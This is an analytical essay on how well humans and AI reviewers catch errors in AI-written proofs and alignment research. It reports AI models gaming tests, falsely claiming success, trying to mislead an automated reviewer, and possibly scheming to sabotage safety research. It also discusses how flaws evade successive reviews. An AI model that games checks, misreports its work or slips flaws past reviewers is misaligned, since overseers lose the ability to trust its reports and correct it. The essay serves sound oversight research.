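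GPT-5.5 found 13 of the 24 errors (54%) when it read each proof as a whole. Barkallah and colleagues also had it rewrite each proof as a set of short modules, each with its own assumptions, conclusion and argument, and then check the modules one at a time. With this method it found 16 errors (66%), and 17 (71%) when they repeated the checks, so the improvement was only three or four errors. With either method, about a quarter of the objections in a single run matched nothing the referees had reported, though some of those may have been real errors that the referees missed.

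Breaking a proof into modules is a promising way to catch conditions that do not hold, the kind of error that made the Adam and OCB2 proofs fail. In one solution to an olympiad problem, an early step showed that a set could not contain both a number and its negative, but a later step used this as if all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. This mismatch is easy to miss in a long proof, but much easier to see when the exact conclusion of the earlier step appears beside the step that uses it.

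Barkallah and colleagues also collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected an error, so the errors had occurred naturally. When run on a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, both methods still missed about 40% of the 109 known errors after eight attempts at each paper. They also produced several objections per paper that matched no known error.

### Grading without a solution

The First Proof referees could compare AI-written proofs with a human one. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this kind of help matters to AI graders. Experts gave 435 AI-written proofs of competition problems marks from 0 to 7, and six models then marked the same proofs with different amounts of information. The table shows how far the average marks of four of the models were above or below the experts'.

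| Grader | No solution or marking scheme | Solution only | Solution and marking scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.9 | +0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 | +1.0 | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.5 | +1.3 | +0.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +0.7 |

Without help, all six models marked too generously. DeepSeek-R1 hardly improved when given a correct solution but improved greatly with a marking scheme, which lists the steps that earn marks and the claims that earn none. A new research argument comes with neither, so the first column is the most relevant to AI-written research. But these are older models, and the averages don't show which features of the weak proofs led the models to give undeserved marks.

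A formal appearance may be one such feature, since some of the graders in *QEDBench* slightly favoured denser notation. Appearances can also make AI reviewers harsher, as the longer verification accounts did in the restaurant experiment. Xi and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which AI reviewers, like some human referees, favoured papers by well-known authors.

AI reviewers have also accepted fabricated papers after raising concerns about them. Like human reviewers, they can identify a problem but give it too little weight.

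### Published economics proofs

In *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, Toda (2026) tested AI systems on published errors rather than planted ones, asking several models to check the results of four economics papers. Toda had helped identify or correct an error in each paper.

The oldest, Jean Tirole's 1985 paper on asset bubbles, has more than 2,000 citations. In one proof, Tirole argues that as a certain quantity shrinks to zero, the interest rate must approach a particular level. But the paper's stability assumption guarantees this only when the economy is close to its long-run state. Further away, the interest rate could grow without limit while the stock of capital shrinks to nothing. The error, another case of relying on a condition where it doesn't hold, stood for about 40 years.

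None of the models found this error when Toda first asked about the proof. Gemini 3.5 Flash called the argument "logically sound", defended it through several rounds of questions and accepted the error only after Toda uploaded the published correction. Claude Opus 4.8 also endorsed the result at first. Refine listed several minor issues. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro pointed out gaps elsewhere in the proof but considered its core logic correct. When Toda asked why the disputed step followed, ChatGPT recognised the problem, and after several more prompts it constructed a counterexample and proved it valid. Toda had switched off ChatGPT's web search and memory, and the counterexample differed from the published one.

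In response to the first question, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro identified errors in two of the papers. Toda's conclusion that no model located a true error without substantial human guidance is too pessimistic about those two, though it is accurate for Tirole's paper. In one of the two, the economist Narayana Kocherlakota had assumed that a sequence that does not converge must keep making jumps larger than some fixed size. ChatGPT gave the counterexample sin(log(t + 1)), which moves back and forth between −1 and 1 forever but in ever smaller steps. It then supplied a correct proof that Toda considers more elegant than the published correction. Gemini and Claude at first approved the original proofs in both papers. However, the corrections had appeared in 2020 and 2023, so ChatGPT may have seen them in training. Toda had also told the models which proof to check, which an ordinary referee would have to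 work out.

Toda thinks that a competent person working with a model like ChatGPT 5.5 Pro would probably do better than a typical economics referee, though that is a low bar. Toda co-wrote one of the four papers. Ten referees and advisers at four journals evaluated it, and as far as Toda could tell, none had read the proofs.

The conversations also lack a control, because Toda challenged the models only where a proof was wrong. A model that gives in to any persistent objection would therefore have seemed to understand the error. Ruling this out would require challenging correct steps as well, to see whether the model defends them. A counterexample is better evidence than a concession because a person can check it without trusting the model.

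## Relying on reviewers to check AI-written alignment research

Toda knew which economics proofs were wrong because economists had already found the errors. Reviewers of AI-written alignment research would have no such record to check their judgments against, and a developer might act on their verdict before anyone discovered a mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, criticise a plan in which each AI model works with human researchers to study how to align the next, more capable model. They then produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new model is scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If the risk looks low enough, the developer deploys the new model, which helps to assess its successor. At first, people set the research directions and write the assessments. Later, AI systems do most of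 both, and people judge the results much as a funding body judges the research it paid for.

A scheming model could sabotage the alignment research it writes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that relying on AI for this research could fail even if no model is scheming, because reviewers could approve a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong.

### How errors could get past reviewers

The argument starts with "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". A task is fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success, and hard to supervise if people's judgement of the results is systematically flawed. Recognising a bus in a photograph is fuzzy but easy to supervise. A much harder task is judging what an honesty test shows about how a model will behave once it has real power. Researchers can't safely give the model that power to find out, so they have to rely on such tests and decide how much they prove.

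Experts disagree about research. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) cites a study in which the correlation between human reviewers' judgements was about 0.41. This disagreement does not show that reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues support that claim mainly with examples from the history of science, such as physicists' long belief in an ether that carried light waves. Nobody appears to have measured how often alignment researchers accept unsound conclusions.

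Physicists gave up the ether after experiments contradicted it. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment research can count on the same kind of correction, because a wrong safety assessment may not be exposed until a dangerous model is deployed.

They then give five reasons why reviewers may find errors in AI-written research harder to catch than errors in human research. The first, optimisation for approval, has the most direct experimental support. In the programming experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, people accepted more wrong programs after the model was trained to win approval. However, these people were students with little time, and nobody has repeated the experiment with alignment research.

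AI systems may also make mistakes that people would not, so reviewers may not think to look for them. In one hypothetical example, an AI system doing research names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model being tested that this is a test. A reviewer who had heard of this problem could easily spot it. The First Proof referees caught several cases of a real mistake that is rare in human papers, inventing theorems and attributing them to other people. It is still a conjecture that experts find unfamiliar mistakes harder to catch.

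Correlated errors become a problem when people combine many papers into one assessment. Suppose someone starts with even odds that a model is scheming, and each of ten papers reports a result that is twice as likely if the model is not scheming. If the results are independent, the odds against scheming rise to 1,024 to 1. If all ten papers rely on the same doubtful assumption and together provide only as much evidence as one result, the odds are 2 to 1. The probability of scheming is then 33% instead of 0.1%, yet a referee could read all ten papers and find nothing wrong.

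Copies of one AI model share their training, so they may be especially likely to make the same assumptions. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some evidence for this. When AI systems tried to stop a model from agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs, 98% of the methods they proposed used the same basic type of training data. But the systems worked from a shared survey of the literature and could see one another's results, conditions that might make human teams converge too.

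The volume of AI-written research is already a problem for mathematicians, as the OpenAI manuscripts showed. It is also a problem for alignment research, since the systems Chen and colleagues tested proposed 1,601 methods, far more than people could check by rerunning them.

The most speculative reason is that aligning very capable systems may require arguments that people cannot follow, perhaps because they lack the necessary concepts. There is no clear example yet. The closest may be the largely unintelligible solutions that an OpenAI model wrote after being trained only to produce correct answers, but those were for grade-school math problems, so only the presentation was hard to follow.

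Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many of the errors models currently make are fairly easy to catch. On impossible coding tasks, for instance, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These figures show that models produce misleading work, but they don't show that careful reviewers miss it.

People who know that AI-written research is unreliable can give it less weight. A thousand AI-written papers might then change their minds only as much as ten papers they trusted, and the main harm would be wasted effort rather than false confidence. But to give the papers the right weight, people need to know roughly how many flaws remain after review, and it is easy to underestimate that number.

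### What a second review would catch

Suppose 200 papers each contain one serious flaw. Reviewers have a 90% chance of catching each flaw in half the papers and a 10% chance in the other half. After each review, the developer removes the papers whose flaws the reviewers caught and sends the rest to new, equally able reviewers.

| | Easy flaws caught | Hard flaws caught | Total caught | Total if every flaw had a 50% chance |
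|---|---|---|---|---|
| First review | 90 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Second review | 9 | 9 | 18 | 50 |
| Third review | 1 | 8 | 9 | 25 |
| Never caught | 0 | 73 | 73 | 25 |

The first review catches 100 flawed papers and misses 10 with easy flaws and 90 with hard ones. The second catches only 18 of the remaining 100. A developer who saw only the totals could easily assume that every flaw was equally easy to catch. The drop from 100 to 18 would then imply that each review caught 82% of the flawed papers and that about four were left after the second, when 82 would actually be left.

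The size of this effect depends on how much the flaws differ in difficulty. If m is the average chance of catching a flaw and v is the variance of that chance across flaws, then

share missed by two reviews = (1 − m)² + v

In this example, the average chance of missing a flaw, m, is 0.5. Each flaw's chance of being missed is 0.4 above or below that average, so the variance, v, is 0.4², or 0.16. The share of flaws missed twice is therefore m² + v = 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41, or 82 of the 200 papers.

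Real flaws may differ less than this in how easy they are to find. In *EduPanel*, experts caught 29% of the smallest planted errors in an AI system's ratings, 41% of the medium ones and 55% of the largest. With equal numbers of each, the first review would catch about 42% of the errors and the second about 40% of the rest. However, each rate is an average over errors of the same size, which probably also vary in how easy they are to notice, and a wrong rating is much simpler than a flaw in a research argument. The fall from 50% to 18% shows what could happen if many flaws are very hard to find, and is not an estimate for alignment research.

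Review alone removes easy flaws from one batch of papers, and the next batch starts with the original mix of easy and hard flaws. If developers also train their models on the approved papers, that mix can change. Suppose the next 200 flawed papers resemble those that survived the first review, with 20 easy flaws and 180 hard ones. The first review of the new batch would then catch only 36 flaws instead of 100. Training might also reduce the total number of flawed papers, which would offset some of the harm. The danger is that the approval rate would rise whether flaws had become rarer or only harder to catch.

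A second review helps more if it has different weaknesses from the first. If the second review had a 50% chance of catching each remaining flaw, easy or hard, it would catch 50 rather than 18. Litvak found a similar benefit from combining AI reviewers, though even together they missed some errors.

AI reviewers can also be misled by the appearance of rigour. Ebadian and colleagues built their pairs of sound and flawed experiment designs with automated alignment research in mind. The strongest models chose the sound design 86–88% of the time in side-by-side comparisons. When Claude Opus 5 scored each design separately, as a reviewer of a new proposal would have to, it scored the sound one higher only about 69% of the time.

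The models often identified the flaw but excused it as standard practice, or preferred the flawed design because it was more specific. One model favoured a design that leaked information it should have withheld, on the grounds that the leak was openly disclosed. If such a model did a second review, it might therefore approve well-presented errors that people had missed.

### Evidence about how the research was produced

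Reviewers can evaluate the process that produced a paper as well as the paper itself, a distinction Joe Carlsmith draws in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). A detective may believe a detailed, consistent alibi partly because few people could invent one that good. If the suspect were a superintelligence, the same alibi would prove much less.

This kind of evidence matters most when a flaw is hard to find. Suppose that sound papers always pass review. Passing then multiplies the odds that a paper is sound rather than flawed by 10 if the flaw is easy to find, but by only about 1.1 if it is hard to find, because 90% of papers with hard flaws also pass. A reader's confidence that a paper has no hard flaw must therefore come almost entirely from something other than the review.

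Carlsmith suggests studying how a model's performance carries over from work that people can check to work that they can't. For example, researchers could train a model on easy physics problems and test it on medium ones. If it did well, they would have some reason to trust it on hard problems they could not check. They could also examine the model's internals for signs that it was trying to do good research. Logs and code are simpler evidence of how the work was done, and they helped an AI auditor find faults that automated research systems had left out of their papers.

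However, success on medium problems does not guarantee success on hard ones. Bowkis and colleagues add that training on a substitute task works only as well as the evaluation it relies on. A model that learns to predict the results of honesty tests may learn little about honesty if those tests do not measure it well. Carlsmith accepts that a scheming model could behave misleadingly while people studied it. Well-intentioned authors can also produce unsound proofs, as Rogaway did when he tried to prove that OCB2 was secure.

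Carlsmith is more optimistic about research that people can test with experiments or check with formal methods, because scientists have a fairly good record of evaluating it. Carlsmith worries more about "conceptual" research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it, as in philosophy. Carlsmith considers a safety case at least partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different experimental results into an accurate estimate of risk. Bowkis and colleagues expect correlated errors to do the most damage at this step.

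Carlsmith and Bowkis and colleagues disagree mainly about how much experimental research can achieve before people have to trust much AI-written conceptual work. Carlsmith hopes that AI systems can first do large numbers of experiments to improve oversight methods. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even routine experiments involve judgement. For example, an AI system that searches another model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, what situations to create and how to interpret the responses. If reviewers cannot judge those decisions reliably, the experiments are a weaker basis for improving oversight than Carlsmith hopes.

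### Research judged by tests chosen in advance

Developers can avoid some of these judgements by choosing problems where a test measures success. Anthropic's study with nine copies of Claude examined how well a stronger model can learn from a weaker one's answers, and scored each training method by how much of the performance gap between the two models it closed. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in seven days. The copies of Claude closed 97% after another five days and about 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues' own account of the study, argues that automating this kind of research is already practical.

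But The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the high-scoring method produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic applied it to a production model. A referee who relied on the 97% score would have overestimated how well the method works elsewhere, even if every number in the paper was correct.

Chen and colleagues used a broader set of tests in August 2026. They chose ten known alignment failures, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to train the failure out of a small model and tried to improve the model's scores on three to five public benchmarks. The researchers kept another benchmark hidden and rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

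For all ten failures, the method with the best public scores also beat the original model on the hidden benchmark. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly all of them appeared in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When the AI systems optimised only one benchmark, their method did not generalise, so the variety of tests seems to have mattered.

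Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also proposed methods for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The best AI method beat the best human one for all seven. However, the AI systems had an advantage because they could revise their methods after seeing the scores and had about 150 attempts to choose from, while the human researchers had to submit their ideas without testing them.

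None of these results required a referee to find an argument convincing, so there was less opportunity for selection on approval. But selection on test scores can cause a similar problem, because it also favours methods that exploit weaknesses in the tests. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of these only resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score, but eight tried to mislead the automated reviewer that had to approve each method. Claude Opus 4.8 made the final judgement on suspected cheating and may have overlooked tricks that other copies of itself considered acceptable, so the true rate could be higher.

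The tests also cannot measure a failure that nobody has thought to test for. Chen and colleagues list this among the main unsolved problems, along with failures that appear only when a model works on its own for days. Training with their methods took about 30 minutes, and they did not check whether the improvements would last through extensive further training. A method could also have damaged an ability outside the three areas they measured.

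In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created only about 2,400 training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65% on a behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released model. But Claude Sonnet 5 had spent around 60 hours trying to raise scores on this kind of audit, so the 65% is weaker evidence of general alignment than a score on a test Sonnet had not optimised for.

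People still have to decide whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests. Choosing a test in advance stops researchers from changing the standard after they see the results, but it does not show that the standard was right. If a deception benchmark measures only one narrow kind of lie, every method AI systems develop with it may have the same weakness. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose problems with public benchmarks, partly because Bowkis and colleagues had warned about harder problems that lack them. Their success shows that AI systems can do some useful alignment research without much expert review, but it does not show that they can do so on problems without such benchmarks.

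### A blinded trial with safety researchers

A 2025 research agenda proposed testing reviewers by giving a group of AI safety researchers faulty research, or a faulty model, without telling them what was wrong with it. If they missed fairly simple flaws, nobody should expect them to find more complex ones. The author later decided that the experiment mostly would not work as designed, but thought a similar one might. No one appears to have published such a trial using AI-written alignment research.

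The closest test is a small experiment in *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026). Their AI research system wrote a paper on predicting the effects of mutations in proteins, and they planted 36 errors in the paper that misrepresented the underlying code or logs. Eight machine-learning researchers had one hour to find them.

| | Paper and code | Paper, code, full records and AI audit assistant |
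|---|---|---|
| Participants | 4 | 4 |
| Problems reported | 21 | 33 |
| Reports that matched a planted error | 1 | 14 |
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.5 |

Participants without the assistant each found less than 1% of the planted errors on average, and those with it found about 10%. But an hour is very little time to check a paper against a large codebase. Some of the errors may have contradicted only the logs, which the group without the assistant did not have. Because the other group had both the assistant and the extra records, the experiment doesn't show how much each helped. Some reports that matched no planted error may have identified other real errors.

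Other researchers tested language models, and people assisted by them, on nine machine-learning codebases and sabotaged variants of them. Given one random sabotaged codebase and one random honest one, the best model would rate the sabotaged one as more suspicious about 77% of the time. Its first proposed fix was right in 42% of cases, and people with AI help did slightly worse overall. This test is closer to alignment research in one respect, because the flaws were meant to escape notice, but it concerned code rather than the conclusions people draw from experiments.

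The validators who checked Ebadian and colleagues' pairs knew that one design in each pair was an altered copy, so their results do not show how often an expert would notice such a flaw without being warned.

A more informative trial would give alignment researchers AI-written papers in their own speciality. Each paper would have a sound version and a version with a single fatal flaw. Each reviewer would see only one version of a paper, would not know how many of the papers were flawed, and would have at least a full working day to review each one. Reviewers would record separately what problems they noticed, how serious they thought those problems were, and whether they would rely on the paper's conclusion.

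New reviewers could then read the papers that passed. If detection fell from 50% to 18%, the trial could reveal the drop with about 67 flawed papers in the first round and the 33 or so that passed it. With an equal number of reviews of sound papers, the trial would need about 200 reports, twice as many as the First Proof referees wrote in June. Detecting a fall from 42% to 40%, as in the example based on teaching videos, would take thousands of reports.

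To test whether training on reviewers' approval makes flaws harder to detect, a study should include papers from a model trained that way and papers from the same model before that training. Planted flaws alone would not test this, because no model would have learned to get them past reviewers. Researchers would have to find the flaws in the models' papers independently of the reviewers, for example by rerunning the experiments or testing the conclusions on new models.

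They would also need to agree on what counts as a flaw. When Ebadian and colleagues' validators rejected a planted flaw, they usually agreed that the method had changed but disagreed that the change had clearly made the experiment worse. Such disputes would probably be more common in alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using completed research whose results the AI systems could not have seen in training, so that investigators already know the answer.

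The trial should also test whether reviewers can combine evidence. One group could receive ten correct papers that all depend on the same questionable assumption, and another group ten correct papers with similar results but independent assumptions. Both would estimate the probability that a model is safe. If the two groups gave equally confident answers, the first group would have failed to notice the shared assumption.
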